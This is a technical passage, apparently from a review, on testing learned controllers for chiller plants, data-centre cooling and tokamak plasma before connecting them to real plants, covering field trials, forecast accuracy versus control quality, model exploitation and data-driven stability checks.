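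To improve the models' test scores, Luo and colleagues cut down the inputs. For each prediction, they started with the actions that directly affect the predicted quantity and added a handful of important measurements. They also divided the network into separate branches, so that a forecast of water flow, for instance, would depend mainly on the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump. The test scores improved, but the ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse, which the researchers accepted. If they had chosen models by prediction error, they would have rejected some of these improvements.

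Engineers can run these tests without controlling the plant, either before or during a shadow run. The tests are probably the most useful thing in the paper for anyone who has only an incumbent's log, but they don't cover everything the controller does. They can include only relationships that somebody already knows or can find in the records, and the records help only where the rules used different settings in similar conditions. Each test changes one action, while BCOOLER may change several at once. The forecasts also end after 15 minutes, so a model could pass every test and still make the plant oscillate slowly over several hours.

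### Discarding most of the data

Even after these changes, the models could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, which mattered because the pumps consume a lot of power. The team solved the problem by training only on data from BCOOLER's own control, although there was about ten times as much data from operation under the rules.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the rules had tied the pumps too closely to other variables for a model to isolate the pumps' effect. BCOOLER's data contained a much wider range of actions and states, partly because the controller experimented in 5% of steps and partly because daily retraining kept changing its choices.

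No shadow run, however long, could have supplied these data, because it would only have produced more of the kind of records the team discarded. Useful data came slowly even in closed loop. The plant produces about 300 readings a day, and the facility managers expected BCOOLER to perform as well as the rules within a few weeks.

How much each remedy helped is uncertain, because measuring it would have required running two versions of BCOOLER side by side through enough different weather, which Luo and colleagues say was not feasible during the trial. The evidence that the models ignored actions is strong, because the researchers observed it directly. Their explanation for the pump problem is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it separately.

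### The comparison on alternating days

To measure the savings, the team ran each plant with BCOOLER and the rules on alternate days for three months, so that both controllers had similar weather and mixes of weekdays and weekends. They then grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

Suppose a plant uses 400 kW in cool hours and 800 kW in hot ones under the rules, and 10% less in both under the AI. If 60% of the hours under the rules are hot but only 40% of the hours under the AI are, average power is 640 kW under the rules and 504 kW under the AI, an apparent saving of 21%. Comparing cool hours with cool hours and hot with hot gives the correct 10%.

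BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. It met the measurement constraints about as often as the rules did. It saved most in cool weather and at low load, possibly because a controller has few choices when equipment runs near full capacity. Some of the savings came from making the condenser water colder, which took more power in the cooling towers but saved the chillers more than that.

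The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues give several possible reasons, including more training data, software fixes and autumn weather. The 9% and 13% savings are therefore averages across changing versions of the controller, and they don't show what the first version would have saved.

The researchers excluded the two hours after every handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. Handovers were daily, so this removed about a twelfth of the time. The exclusion makes the comparison of settled operation fairer, but the savings figures do not cover the transition, when energy use could have surged or temperatures swung as BCOOLER took over.

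One controller could also leave extra cooling work for the other. If BCOOLER's days tended to end with slightly warmer water in the pipes, the rule-based controller would use energy to cool it during hours that the analysis leaves out. Luo and colleagues report no such effect, and BCOOLER could hardly have planned one with forecasts that reach only 15 minutes ahead. A more serious limit is that each controller ran for about a day at a time, so a problem that needs several days to develop would have had little chance to appear.

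### Switching chillers and returning control

The plant's constraints allowed the chillers to turn on and off no more than once every two hours, to prevent them from cycling. Before stopping a chiller, a controller therefore has to predict whether the remaining ones can carry the load for two hours, but BCOOLER's networks could forecast only 15 minutes ahead.

The team stopped letting the networks choose how many chillers to run and used hand-written rules instead, based on engineering knowledge and past data. The networks then chose the remaining actions. The savings therefore came from both learned control and the new rules, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

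As with the heat and power units in Darmstadt, the log of a shadow run would have given little idea of how often BCOOLER would switch chillers when in control, because the two-hour limit would have applied to the incumbent's switches.

The old rules ran each plant by default. BCOOLER began sending recommendations once it was ready, but the plant accepted them only after an operator flipped a switch, so the period before that was in effect a shadow run. Control returned to the rules in any of these cases:

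- BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the permitted tolerance.
- It produced no action, because of a software fault or because its constraints conflicted.
- The researchers or the building-system provider felt uncomfortable with its recommendations and switched it off.

After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume, whereas the Darmstadt network's fallback handed control back automatically.

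The 59 action constraints sometimes conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. Facility managers can easily say whether a situation is acceptable, but they had never needed to write down every limit as a formula. The team found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER's choices with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if a constraint had not forbidden it, and the team worked with Trane to relax the constraint. A shadow log is well suited to finding this sort of mistake because the comparison doesn't require knowing how the plant would respond.

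### A 47°F setpoint and a 45°F limit

At one point, BCOOLER was trying to make the chilled water as warm as its constraints allowed. The limit was 45°F at the main supply sensor, which measures the water leaving the plant. Each chiller also has its own sensor, which it uses to reach its setpoint. The two sensors should have read about the same, but the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher:

| Chiller setpoint | Chiller's own sensor | Main supply sensor |
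|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 45°F | 43°F |
| 47°F | 47°F | 45°F |

BCOOLER learned the difference from its data and set the chiller to 47°F. The main sensor then read 45°F, exactly at the limit.

Luo and colleagues do not describe anyone reviewing this setpoint in a shadow log, so we can only infer what a reviewer would have concluded. A reviewer who saw 47°F proposed beside a 45°F limit would probably have recorded a violation, and an automatic check that compared the two numbers would certainly have done so. A more careful reviewer could have reached the right answer, because the log would also contain both sensors' readings under the incumbent, which would show the 2°F difference. This makes the case easier than the reactor's, where the log lacked the necessary information.

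The suspicious reviewer would still have had reason for concern. Luo and colleagues show that technicians recalibrated the chiller sensors at some stage, which made the readings jump suddenly. If that removed the 2°F difference between the two sensors, a 47°F setpoint would produce 47°F at the main sensor until the model adapted. And if the main sensor was the inaccurate one and was reading low, the building was getting water warmer than 45°F even though the constraint appeared to hold.

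Warmer chilled water doesn't always save energy either. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated a chiller that became about 3% more efficient for each 1 °C rise in water temperature. But the plant had to pump more of the warmer water to deliver the same cooling, and above about 8 °C (46°F) the fans also had to work harder. The plant used slightly more energy under two common rules for raising the water temperature than it did with a fixed setpoint. A reviewer could not have judged from the proposed temperature alone whether BCOOLER's choice was efficient.

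### AI cooling control in 2025 and 2026

The most substantial later trial was in a commercial data centre in China in 2024. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that was trained entirely on historical records and then ran the fans and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms. The operator first let it control only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the researchers observed no temperature violations.

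This complicates the lesson from BCOOLER, because the historical records came from conventional controllers and covered a narrow range of actions. Zhan and colleagues compensated by adding knowledge that was not in the log, namely which sensors stood near which cooling units and a symmetry that the physical laws obey. They also penalized the controller for departing from recorded actions. Data from a conventional controller can be enough to train a good one if engineers add such knowledge, but the researchers still had to connect theirs to the cooling system to find out that it was good. On a small test rig with 22 servers, two competing learned controllers used little energy but let the air in front of the servers get too warm.

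Zhan and colleagues report that the learned controller reduced the ratio of electricity used by the room's cooling units to electricity used by the servers by 14 to 21%. This ratio leaves out the chillers' electricity, although the learned controller tended to open the water valves slightly further, which can increase the chillers' work. The comparison was also looser than BCOOLER's. The highest figure comes from comparing a single day in November with conventional control in May. In a separate test, the two controllers ran for consecutive fortnights in June and July, and the learned controller again used less energy across the range of server loads.

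NTT, a data centre operator, uses a system from etalytics to optimize its cooling. NTT says its chillers used 19.1% less energy in the first few months, over the range of outdoor temperatures in that period, and it expects savings of up to 25% over a full year. These figures are NTT's own and cover only the chillers, whose energy use can fall partly because the cooling towers use more, as happened with BCOOLER's colder condenser water. The plant doesn't carry out the optimizer's suggestions if communication fails, if setpoints leave their permitted ranges or if staff switch the optimizer to manual.

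In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller in an occupied house for one month and a controller that plans ahead with an engineered model for another. They estimate that the learned controller would take about a third less engineering effort to set up in another house. Its difficulties included starting safely and mismatches between the states and actions in its model and those of the real house. A low prediction error would not rule out either problem.

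An owner's likely savings depend heavily on the control system already in place. For a simulated office in Brisbane, Zhao and colleagues calculated the best achievable result in two problems without energy storage. A good rule came within 1.3% of it in one and 0.18% in the other. Even a fixed condenser water setpoint was only 2.9% worse than the best result. BCOOLER's savings of 9% and 13% are much larger, perhaps because real plants have more equipment to coordinate and faults that fixed rules don't correct, or because matching days by temperature and load left some other differences between them. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

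Larger savings were possible with a large tank for storing chilled water. The learned controller cut the weekly electricity cost by 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best rule and 17.4% for a schedule made with perfect knowledge of the future. But a second controller, trained in the same way from a different random starting point, saved only 4.0%, less than the best rule.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the BCOOLER evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked data centre operators what they would let an adequately trained AI system do. Only 31% would let it control equipment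 settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, while 71% would trust it to analyse sensor data and alarms. The few organizations with relevant experience seldom publish their results for fear of giving away a competitive advantage.

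## Plasma control in a tokamak: accurate forecasts and poor control

BCOOLER's early models forecast the chiller plants' behavior well, but their forecasts did not depend on the controller's actions. Fusion researchers have tested more directly whether good forecasts lead to good control. They measured the prediction errors of several learned plant models, trained a controller inside each one, and ran each controller outside the model it was trained in.

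The plant here is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that holds a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms break up into charged particles. Magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls, and a strong electric current flows through it. The magnetic controller reads sensors around the vessel and sets the coil voltages to keep the plasma's current, position and shape at their targets. On EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, the controller does this every millisecond.

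Each coil affects the others as well as the plasma, much as the heaters in the two-zone oven affected each other's zones. A vertically stretched plasma holds its heat better, but a small drift up or down grows by itself. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, where this drift grew at a rate of more than 1.4 kHz. The controller acted at 10 kHz, so it had about seven steps before a drift nearly tripled.

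### Why train a controller in a learned model

Conventional magnetic control combines precomputed coil voltages with a set of PID loops, and engineers have to redo much of the design when the target shape changes. Reinforcement learning could save them this effort, but a controller may need a million training steps, and its early attempts could easily end a real discharge.

Physics-based simulators can replace the machine during training, but they are slow. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies in parallel, and training still generally took one to three days. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a neural network to imitate the Chinese tokamak HL-3, using only logs of discharges under PID control (*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*). Training a controller inside that network took 22 minutes on one consumer graphics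 card. They point out that ITER, the large international fusion reactor, should be able to start a new pulse as little as 30 minutes after the last one.

Some quantities have no accurate simulator. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) wanted to control how fast the plasma rotates at each depth between core and edge. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, they describe training their models on about 18,000 past discharges of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

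These models predict the plasma's next state from recent states and coil voltages, then use that prediction as an input for the following step. Researchers usually judge them by prediction error on recorded discharges. They do not measure action agreement here, because they are not testing whether the new controller imitates the old one.

### Sixteen models of one tokamak

*From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model that closely followed a record of 1,314 steps. Control inside a learned model also stayed within tolerance. But in a real discharge, the plasma drifted after control passed from PID to a learned controller at 1.6 seconds. The paper presents this discharge as the reason for the study, not as one of its results.

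For the main comparison, they replaced the real machine with FGE, a physics-based simulator calibrated to an EXL-50U discharge. A single controller ran thousands of simulated discharges, with random variations added to its voltages as excitation, to produce four datasets. In the first, the plasma's properties and the target current stayed fixed. The second varied properties such as pressure and conductivity, the third ramped the current from 495 kA to values between 200 and 700 kA, and the fourth did both. The researchers trained separate models on 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 discharges from each dataset, 16 models in all.

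The researchers measured every model's prediction error on new discharges of all four kinds. They then trained a controller inside each of the four models that had been trained on 5,000 discharges, and ran these controllers in FGE without further changes. Each controller had to bring the current from 495 kA to 400, 500 or 600 kA and hold the plasma's outline for 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The researchers tested each controller under six conditions, running each target once with standard plasma properties and once with altered ones.

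| What varied in the model's training data | Prediction error | Conditions completed | Average share of the 400 steps reached | Share reached in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Plasma properties | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

Three controllers each completed 83.3% of their conditions. Among these three, the controller from the most accurate model failed earliest and the one from the least accurate model failed latest.

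The evidence for this order is thin. Each of the three failed in only one condition, and with one controller per model and one run per condition, a different random start might well have changed the order. On the way to 400 kA with the standard plasma, the controller from the most accurate model failed at step 173 and the one from the 0.708 model at step 377. All five failures in the table occurred with standard rather than altered plasma properties, which is the reverse of what most people would expect.

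The table doesn't show how far each controller was from the target current. In the two standard-plasma conditions that both controllers completed, the most accurate model's controller missed the target by 5.0 kA on average, compared with 10.9 kA for the controller from the 0.708 model. With altered plasma properties, the most accurate model's controller did worse, missing by 12.7 kA compared with 8.3 kA. The most accurate model therefore gave better control in some respects, but nearly doubling the prediction error did not make control clearly worse.

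Splitting the errors by type of discharge makes this more surprising. In standard plasmas with changing current, the 0.708 model had an error of 1.400, eight times the other model's 0.172. Four of the six control tests changed the current by about 100 kA, the kind of change the 0.708 model forecast badly, yet its controller completed three of those four. Part of the difference may come from scaling. Shi and colleagues divide each error by the typical spread of the quantity, apparently in the model's own training data. If a model was trained at nearly constant current, its current errors would be divided by a smaller number and so come out larger.

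As the first model's training data grew from 500 to 5,000 discharges of the same narrow kind, its error on familiar conditions fell from 0.345 to 0.135, but its average error on the other three kinds of conditions rose from 0.960 to 1.060. An engineer who tested it only on familiar conditions would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise in error elsewhere. The log of an ordinary shadow run would probably be even narrower, because this dataset at least included excitation.

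Performance inside the learned model was also a poor guide to performance in FGE. All four controllers completed their test runs in the learned model, although the current drifted below its target in each. The controller from the 0.708 model had one of the two largest drifts but lasted longest in FGE.

Shi and colleagues trained a second set of controllers with random disturbances added to their voltages, a common way to make a controller robust. These controllers completed 5 of 24 runs, while those trained without disturbances completed 19 of 24. The team tried only one noise setting, so this is weak evidence against the technique in general.

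All the controllers were tested in the FGE simulator, not on a real tokamak. The two models trained with varied plasma properties also received those properties as inputs, while the other two did not, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training data. This does not affect the comparison between the 0.381 and 0.708 models, since both received the properties as inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not identify the mechanism behind the mismatch.

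### How the plant responds to a change in action

Research on other machines suggests why accurate forecasts can accompany poor control. Choosing an action requires predicting how the result would change if the action were slightly different. As with the chiller plants, average prediction error barely measures the accuracy of those predictions when the recorded actions vary little.

Suppose a plasma's sideways position x, in millimetres from its target, follows

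x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t),

where u is a coil voltage relative to its usual value. In the log, u varies around zero by about 1 volt. Model P has the correct response of 0.5 mm per volt, but all its forecasts are 0.4 mm too high. Model Q has no such bias, but its response is only 0.2 mm per volt. Its typical error is therefore 0.3 mm, which makes it the better forecaster.

Now let each model choose the voltage that it expects to bring the plasma exactly to its target in one step:

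- Model P chooses u = −2x − 0.8. The plasma goes to 0.4 mm from the target and stays there.
- Model Q chooses u = −5x, so the next position is x − 2.5x = −1.5x. The plasma swings from side to side, and each swing is 50% larger than the last.

For models like these two,

mean squared error = bias² + (error in the response)² × (variance of u).

The controller that produced the log determines the variance of u. If that controller had varied the voltage by 5 volts instead of 1, model Q's typical error would have been 1.5 mm, and model P would have been the obvious choice.

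The Jacobian is the full set of responses to every action and every part of the state. *Open-DiffLoco* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots, notes that fitting a model to minimize average squared error doesn't by itself limit the error in the Jacobian. The model's predictions must also be smooth. For example, a forecast error of 0.1 sin(50u) mm never exceeds 0.1 mm, but it can change the predicted response by as much as 5 mm per volt.

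*Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition* (Jackson, Tracy et al., 2022) compares two ways of training a model in simulation. One fits the model to recorded motion alone. The other also penalizes the model when its Jacobian differs from that of a simplified physics model. A controller used each model to return a four-rotor drone to a fixed point from 50 starting conditions, in many of which the drone was far away, moving fast or almost upside down. The controller succeeded 18% of the time with the first model and 80% with the second.

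The controller succeeded 82% of the time with the simplified physics model alone, so fitting a model only to the recordings had made control much worse. Combining the two sources reduced the median tracking error in successful flights to 0.11, from 0.30 with the physics model.

Jackson and colleagues compared prediction errors on another task, in which a simulated airplane slows sharply to land on a perch. Over 100 test flights, the model trained with the Jacobian penalty forecast the motion less accurately than the other model, but it followed the planned path better and had a much lower Jacobian error. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the lower Jacobian error may explain the better control. This is plausible but not proven, because the two models also learned from different amounts of data (8 flights for the better controller and 24 for the other), and nobody varied the Jacobian error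 by itself.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the general problem objective mismatch. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) credits Lambert and colleagues with showing in 2020 that a model's error can fall while control gets worse. It also cites attempts to train models on what matters for the controller's reward instead of on likelihood, the usual measure of fit to the data.

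### Errors that training exploits

A controller that learns inside a model tries many actions and keeps those that score well, including some that score well only because the model is wrong. Sonker and colleagues describe this problem, called model exploitation, as one in which the controller performs well in simulation but fails on the real system.

Suppose 100 ways of driving the coils would each score 50 points on the real machine, and the model misjudges each score by about 2 points at random. The one that looks best will score about 55 in the model but still 50 on the machine. The typical error of 2 points understates this gap because the option with the highest score is usually one that the model overrates by an unusually large amount. Retesting that option in the same model would give 55 again.

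As with the driving policies, errors can also compound once the controller takes the plasma into states that the training data never covered.

Sonker and colleagues trained 25 models and picked one at random for each simulated discharge, so a controller gained little from exploiting the errors of any single model. This works only if the models make different errors. If no past discharge used a certain combination of heating and gas, all 25 may be wrong about it in the same way. The researchers assume that the real tokamak behaves within the range the models cover. Because time on the tokamak is scarce, they also had to test the finished controller in the same models, though they combined the forecasts differently.

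The models' prediction errors did not reflect another difference between the models and the machine. The models learned from smooth rotation profiles that researchers reconstruct after a discharge, while the controller had to use rougher estimates made in real time. The team added noise to the controller's inputs during training to prepare it for these estimates, and describes the results on DIII-D as promising.

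### Forecasts with and without new measurements

The usefulness of a prediction error also depends on how often new measurements correct the forecast. In a shadow run, live readings can correct a model at every step, but a controller that trains inside a model may rely on hundreds of successive predictions with no real measurements between them.

Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, studied this with a simulated wheeled robot on a figure-of-eight path. They kept the robot's controller the same and varied the state estimator, the program that works out the robot's position from imperfect sensors. They tested six estimators in 24 conditions, with faults such as noisy readings and periods when no landmarks were visible. For each condition, they checked whether an offline test would pick the estimator that later kept the robot closest to its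 path.

One test replayed a recorded drive, including the landmark measurements, and led to a non-optimal choice of estimator in 5 of the 24 conditions. The other ran each estimator for 20 steps without landmark measurements and led to a non-optimal choice in 18. The second test mostly measured how fast the estimators drift without measurements, whereas in operation the robot usually received new ones. Wrong choices increased tracking error modestly, by an average of 2.7 cm for the second test and 0.5 cm for the first.

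Even over 80 steps, forecasts with measurements at every step ranked the estimators in nearly the same order as in operation, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Without measurements, the correlation fell to 0.32, and choosing by the test gave a non-optimal estimator in all 24 conditions.

Replay was not the better test for every controller. When Raghavan and Singh repeated the comparison with a controller that followed a timetable along the path, replay picked a non-optimal estimator in 18 of 24 conditions, while the measurement-free test did so in 15. An engineer therefore can't assume that a test that worked for one controller will work for another, even on the same robot.

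In another experiment, the controller received artificial position errors, each averaging 0.30 m. A rapidly alternating error led to a tracking error of 0.25 m, because the controller partly smoothed it out. A lasting displacement after a sensor outage led to one of 0.64 m. An error in the robot's heading, with no position error, led to one of 0.29 m.

These were errors in estimating the present state, not in predicting how a plant responds to actions, so the study doesn't explain the EXL-50U results. It also covers only one simulated robot.

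### Controllers that ran on real tokamaks

Controllers trained entirely in simulation can work well on a real tokamak. Degrave and colleagues trained theirs in the simulator FGE, configured for the TCV tokamak, and ran them on TCV without retuning. A single neural network controlled all 19 coils. In a basic test with plasma currents of up to 150 kA, the typical error was 0.62 kA in the current and 0.75 cm in the plasma's outline, within the targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. Other controllers produced unusual plasma shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

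This simulator was probably adequate mainly because it used physics to calculate the response to actions. FGE uses circuit equations to calculate how a coil's voltage changes the currents in the other coils, the vessel and the plasma, and the balance of forces to calculate the plasma's shape. These equations also apply to voltages that nobody has tried. Degrave and colleagues considered improving their controllers with data from past TCV experiments, but doubted that the data were varied enough, especially for new shapes.

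They then used TCV data to estimate the delay and noise in the sensors and the delay and offset in the power supplies, which the equations left out. (In the reactor example, one minute of delay made a stable loop unstable.) They could not know the plasma's pressure, resistivity and current profile in advance, so they varied these between simulated discharges over ranges taken from experiments. The controller did not receive these values as inputs and had to work across the full ranges.

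Degrave and colleagues also knew that the simulator was unreliable in certain states. They penalized the controller for approaching those states and stopped the simulation when it entered them, which prevented it from exploiting the simulator's errors. They used the same method for a hardware fault. A power supply could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, and the controller learned to apply more voltage at those moments. Such penalties help only with errors somebody already knows about.

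On TCV, some quantities, such as how far the plasma was stretched, still settled slightly off target. Model P in the example above produced this kind of error, which is undesirable but does not make the plasma unstable. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) changed the controller and its training to reduce these steady errors, and tested the new versions on TCV.

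A second simulator can catch some of the errors that a controller exploits in the first. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), researchers trained a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in a physics-based simulator. They then compared it with the existing controller in an independent simulator connected to the tokamak's control software before testing it on the machine.

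Controllers trained in models learned from logs have also worked on hardware. The controller that Wu and colleagues trained in their model of HL-3 ran the real tokamak for 400 milliseconds without retuning, although the model had learned only from discharges under PID control. The controller's targets came from half a second of a recorded discharge, so it could probably stay near states that the logs covered. The model was much less reliable outside those states. After training on discharges of 300 to 600 kA, its prediction of the current in a 700 kA discharge was off by 152.6 kA. Adding two to four discharges at 700 kA to the training data cut the prediction error by about 90%.

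An even simpler model was enough for a narrower task on EXL-50U. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used linear equations that treat the plasma as a rigid conductor, which can move but not change shape. When checked against a real discharge, the model was noticeably wrong about vertical position and some coil currents. The controller trained in it still took over from PID and ran the real plasma for 650 milliseconds. Its radial position error averaged 0.5 cm, compared with 1.6 cm under PID in a similar discharge, and its average error in current was about the same as PID's.

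A conventional PID loop still handled fast vertical control, where the model was weakest. Guo and colleagues had trained the controller for plasmas that rest against a solid limiter. When they tried it on plasmas shaped by a divertor, which uses the magnetic field to direct exhaust away from the main plasma, it could not fully sustain them. They attribute this shortfall to the linear model, which leaves out the changes in plasma shape that matter in a divertor.

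## Checking a candidate controller against plant data before connecting it

The tokamak teams tested their controllers in models of the plant, so errors in those models could mislead them. Engineers can also check a candidate controller directly against the plant's records before connecting it. Some of these checks don't require a plant model, but nearly all need more varied data than an ordinary shadow run provides.

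### Adding a small variation to the valve

Reactors A and B produce the same shadow log because the incumbent always sets the valve to −2 times the temperature deviation. An engineer can tell them apart by adding a small random number v to the incumbent's output every minute, so that u(t) = −2x(t) + v(t). The reactor then follows

x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + b v(t) + noise.

Both reactors still have the 0.7, but b now multiplies a number that the engineer chose and logged. A regression of the next temperature on x and v estimates b. For a variation with a typical size of 0.5 valve units and 400 readings, the standard error (the typical error of the estimate) is about

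noise / (variation × √readings) = 0.1 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.01.

Since b is 0.1 on plant A and 0.2 on plant B, the two values are ten standard errors apart after less than seven hours. Separating them by four standard errors takes 64 minutes with this variation, but would have taken 13 days with the rounding in the incumbent's output. Doubling the variation would cut the time to a quarter.

A real reactor could have any value of b, so the engineer also needs to know how precisely the data predict the candidate's behaviour. A candidate with gain k has the factor 0.7 + (2 − k)b, which multiplies any error in b by the difference between the two controllers' gains. That difference is 9 for the aggressive candidate, which has k = 11. After 400 readings, its estimated factor has a standard error of about 0.1 on either plant. On plant A the estimate is around −0.2, which is safely stable. On plant B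 it is around −1.1, so the data don't yet exclude a factor of −0.95, which would be stable but still very poor. It would take about 1,400 readings, or most of a day, to put the plant B estimate two standard errors from the stability limit of −1.

The gentle candidate takes even longer. Its factor on plant B is 1.02, and showing that this is above 1 would take about two and a half days of data.

Excitation also distinguishes the delayed reactor from the one with a longer memory, although the two gave identical logs under the incumbent. The engineer regresses the next temperature on the last two temperatures and the last two variations. A variation affects the next reading in the reactor with the longer memory, but has no effect until the reading after that in the delayed reactor.

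Deliberately moving the valve disturbs the plant, raising the typical temperature deviation from 0.14 °C to 0.16 °C on plant A and 0.20 °C on plant B. It also means this is no longer a pure shadow run, even though the candidate stays disconnected, so the owner has to agree to it. Most owners would probably accept an extra 0.06 °C to know which reactor they have.

For a supervisory controller, each setpoint change has to last long enough for the lower-level control loops to follow it. If a water loop takes ten minutes to respond and its setpoint changes at random every minute, the water temperature will hardly move, and the log will contain little information about the plant beyond that loop.

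### Calculating the closed loop from recorded readings

Once the data contain enough variation, an engineer can check a candidate without estimating a and b separately. De Persis and Tesi describe how to do this for a linear plant and a candidate of the form u = Kx, where x may be a list of several states and K a table of gains:

1. Put the recorded inputs U and states X into one table, with a column for each reading. Put the states that followed, X₊, into another.
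2. Write down what the candidate would do in each state. For the aggressive candidate, a temperature of 1 goes with a valve position of −11.
3. Find multipliers G for the recorded columns so that they add up to this target. In symbols, UG = K and XG = I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Apply the same multipliers to the states that followed. The result, X₊G, describes how the plant would move from one state to the next under the candidate.

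The reactor has only one state, so two readings are enough if there is no noise. In the first reading below, the reactor is 1 °C above its setpoint and v is zero. In the second, it is at its setpoint and v is 0.5.

| | First reading | Second reading | First − 18 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature deviation, °C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Valve | −2 | 0.5 | −11 |
| Next deviation on plant A, °C | 0.7 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
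| Next deviation on plant B, °C | 0.7 | 0.10 | −1.1 |

The last column gives the aggressive candidate's factors on the two plants, −0.2 and −1.1, calculated without connecting it. The calculation works because responses in a linear plant add up and scale. With several states, X₊G is a matrix whose eigenvalues replace the single factor, and the loop is stable if they all have a magnitude below 1.

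A shadow log without excitation fails at step 3 unless the candidate is the incumbent. The valve position in every reading is −2 times the temperature, and scaling and adding readings keeps that ratio, so no multipliers can produce a temperature of 1 with a valve position of −11 or −0.4. For any other candidate, the two reactor rows in the table need a rank of 2, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other, but the rank stays at 1 however long the shadow run lasts.

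Software may report a rank of 2 anyway, because rounding makes the rows differ slightly. It would then calculate very large multipliers and return a factor that is mostly magnified rounding error. A careful engineer would therefore check the size of the multipliers as well as the rank.

Even the multiplier of 18 in the table would be too large for two noisy readings, because noise of 0.1 °C in the second reading would become an error of 1.8 in the factor. Spreading the multipliers over 400 readings reduces this error to about 0.1, the standard error from the regression.

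The check, as De Persis and Tesi describe it, assumes noise-free data. For the related task of designing a new controller from noisy data, they derive a condition that guarantees stability. They test it on a simulated batch reactor, an unstable system with four states and two inputs. From 15 readings with errors of up to 0.01, the method produced a stabilizing controller, but the guarantee did not cover it. In their simulations the guarantee applied only when the errors were around 0.0001, while the method kept producing stabilizing controllers at 0.01 and did so more than half the time at 0.1. An owner who insisted on the guarantee would need sensors about a hundred times more accurate than the method seems to require, as well as an upper limit on the noise from a source other than the log.

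The batch reactor is unstable, so leaving it or plant B without a controller for long would be risky. De Persis and Tesi propose keeping a known stabilizing controller running and adding the excitation to its output, as with the valve above.

Leaving out a state can be more dangerous than noise. Suppose an engineer applies the check to the delayed reactor, with excitation, but puts only the present temperature and valve position in the table. The present valve position doesn't affect the next reading, so the estimated b is close to zero. The calculated factor is about 0.75 for every candidate, including the one whose swings grow by 4.9% a minute. Adding the previous valve position as a second state solves the problem, but the engineer has to suspect the delay first.

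The other assumption is linearity. Readings within a fraction of a degree of the setpoint can show whether small deviations grow, but not what happens once the valve reaches the end of its range or whether plant B's reaction speeds up more sharply 5 °C above the setpoint.

Wieler, Berberich and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Controller Design via Finite-Horizon Dissipativity*, check whether the closed loop would respect a limit, such as a maximum gain from setpoint to output, without needing state measurements. The check uses only recorded inputs and outputs and the candidate's response to a brief pulse, and an engineer tests the sign properties of one matrix. The method assumes a linear plant with one input and one output. It also requires a recording with an exciting input and no feedback, which would be hard to obtain on plant B.

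The check also covers only a limited number of steps. Under the gentle candidate, a deviation on plant B grows by only 22% in ten minutes, so a ten-minute check with a loose limit could pass an unstable controller. Wieler and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantees for connected systems do not generally hold over a finite horizon, but say that long horizons give good results in practice.

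### Ruling a controller out with old data

Another approach is to look for evidence against a candidate instead of predicting its performance. In *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, Safonov and Tsao (1997) developed a theory for identifying which control laws are consistent with both the performance goals and past data, possibly before anyone connects them. New data rule out some of the candidates, and those that remain are called unfalsified. Early design studies covered PID tuning, a two-link robot arm and a missile autopilot, according to USC's web page *Unfalsified Control Theory*.

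The method depends on an imaginary setpoint called the fictitious reference signal. Wang and Safonov (2005), in *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers*, define it as the signal that would have produced exactly the recorded data if the candidate had been in control the whole time. For a candidate that moves the valve by k units per degree of error, u = k(r − x), so the fictitious reference is

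r̃ = x + u/k.

In general, an engineer applies the inverse of the candidate controller to the recorded inputs and adds the recorded outputs to the result, as *Simple controller design to achieve iso-damping robustness* (2024) describes.

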